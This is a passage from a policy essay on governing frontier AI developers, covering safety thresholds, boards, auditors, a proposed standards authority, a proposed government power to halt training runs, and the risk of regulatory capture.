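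Karnofsky wants policymakers to encourage companies to keep revising their frameworks, and thinks that even pressure to follow voluntary standards could do harm if it comes too early. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) would have governments, academics and civil society help set the thresholds, as independent institutions do for food and medicines, rather than let companies decide alone what is safe enough. They doubt that industry bodies count as independent when frontier developers provide nearly all their funding.

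A law could address much of both concerns by fixing the consequence of passing a threshold while allowing the measurement to be revised. For example, it might require every company to stop when a model passes its threshold, and have an outside body approve the threshold and update it each year. Companies would then gain nothing by writing vaguely about what they would do.

### Boards and shareholders

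A board of directors can stop any project in its company, but using that power is difficult. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors objected, and he returned within a week. The dispute wasn't about a safety threshold, but directors who want to halt a valuable model would need the same employees and investors to accept their decision.

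OpenAI partly strengthened its board's position in October 2025 through an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, who was reviewing the company's restructuring. The agreement lets OpenAI's safety committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds, and it is harder to abandon than a policy the company can rewrite. Anthropic's board still only has to consult the company's trust before changing the safety policy.

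Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the public's interests as well as the shareholders'. Delaware law lets only fairly large shareholders sue over how directors weigh these interests. A member of the public who thought a company had ignored its threshold would have no claim under that law.

Shareholders have a stronger legal remedy if a company misleads them. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Under American law, people who buy newly issued shares can sue over an important false statement in the company's registration documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. In 2010 an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine. The company's shareholders sued because it had told them that safety came first, and they later settled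 for $265 million, compared with California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation.

Liability for misleading investors gives a company more reason to disclose its plans than to keep to its thresholds. The company can protect itself by warning investors that it may continue past them, or by describing its safety plans as aspirations. Any damages go to shareholders, who may lose from a pause that benefits the public. Some might sue if the company paused without having warned them that it could.

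### Evaluators and auditors

Embedded evaluators could do the most to show outsiders whether a company is following its rules. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, the team would verify the company's safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. A team with access during training could discover that a model has passed a threshold months before a customer could.

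Better detection can change what companies do even if evaluators have no power to stop them. In the example of two companies that promised a joint pause, raising the chance of detection from 80% to 90% was enough to make cheating unprofitable. But the evaluators would have to be free to publish what they found. thezvi argues that even well-meaning companies have struggled to give evaluators full access, because they have trade secrets to protect.

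The White House accord of September 2026 relies on auditors. According to Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the companies voluntarily agreed to keep robust internal controls, give an internal team the authority to carry them out, hire an outside auditor to check both, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. As Cato describes it, the accord has no danger threshold and no duty to pause. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had followed its procedures perfectly, even if it was training a model that no procedure could make safe.

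Each company chooses its own auditor. Cato welcomes this because it avoids government licensing, but an experiment in Gujarat, India, gives reason to worry. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, found that these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

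AI auditors may have more to lose from a public mistake than a small Indian firm does, but the conflict of interest is the same. The remedy would be easy to copy. Companies could pay into a common fund, and a third party could assign an auditor to each company.

The Federal Trade Commission could enforce some of these promises, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. But this route is slow, and a frontier developer could train many generations of models before facing a large penalty. For a first deception, the agency usually obtains an order about future conduct, and it can seek large penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2011 and paid a $5 billion penalty for violating it in 2019.

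### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI announced on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for the industry (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They are modelling the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

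FINRA can fine its members, suspend them or bar them from the business. It has this power because federal law requires nearly all firms that trade shares for the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. Without a similar law, an AI authority could do little more than expel a member, and the expelled company could go on training. The authority would then resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which never expelled a member even though it could.

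A voluntary authority could still write one definition of a dangerous capability for all its members, run the common fund for auditors, and make coordinated pausing easier to arrange. Congress could give it legal backing later. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls, and argues that such a body could build on the companies' existing internal safety systems.

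### The power to block a training run

In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's accompanying plan. The plan would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator.

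On 30 November he went further. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as saying that government should be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" if they pose an unacceptable risk. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, so officials wouldn't have to wait for a finished product. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) adds that authorities could also stop training or deployment when a model reached a certain capability level without meeting the safety and security standards for that level. This rule would be a trigger in the full sense, and a public body would judge whether its conditions had been met.

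This proposal addresses the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its own promise. A careful company that stopped under such a law would know its American rivals had to obey the same rule. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since one company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk. The law would not cover developers abroad, and Amodei would restrict China's access to chips to protect the American lead.

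He would also leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with every regulation. Liability makes a company think about harm in advance, but the company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $500 billion that causes $2 trillion of damage can pay at most a quarter of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. A power to block training doesn't depend on what the company can pay afterwards.

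Other governments are moving in this direction more slowly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in November Australia announced a new regulator for frontier developers, with "significant penalties" for breaking rules on security, independent testing and incident reporting. The announcement, which followed a review of how OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, set no thresholds or starting date. In the United States, the federal process for dealing with dangerous models is still voluntary, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

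### Capture and misuse

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He told readers to judge the company by its lobbying. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports him as saying that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own plan.

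In the exchange that thezvi reproduces, Amodei defends Anthropic's record by pointing to sacrifices such as delaying Mythos and aggressively filtering biological content. These decisions are evidence that the company sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but they don't show whether it wants an official to be able to impose them.

The word "imminent" would matter a great deal. A regulator that had to wait until a catastrophe was imminent would be like the bank supervisors who could act only once the capital had gone. Safeguards can take months to build, so a regulator whose power started a few weeks before the danger could do little to prevent it.

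Capture could also happen after a strong law has passed. Westover worries that safety cases would let companies carry on as before with official approval. That worry applies to regulators too, because an agency that can't measure the risk itself would have to rely on the developers' experts and tests. A more radical bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. A general pause would spare officials from judging each model, though they would still have to define "superintelligent" and "advanced".

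Others fear that a government would use the power too readily, or against its opponents. The suspension of Fable 5, after an order that gave no details of the security concern, is a recent example. An official who could halt any training run in the same way could punish a company for its politics, or protect a favoured rival, and say the reasons were secret. Amodei would limit the power to named risks and require a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

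American merger law is a possible model for that process. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and an agency that wants to block the merger has to persuade a judge. An AI regulator might be allowed to halt a training run immediately, because the danger could grow during a trial, but the order would lapse after 30 days unless a court extended it. A politically motivated order could then delay a company by a month, which is shorter than the delay Anthropic chose for itself in November.

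Congress may take up such a law in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects President Trump to veto any regulation of AI, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.
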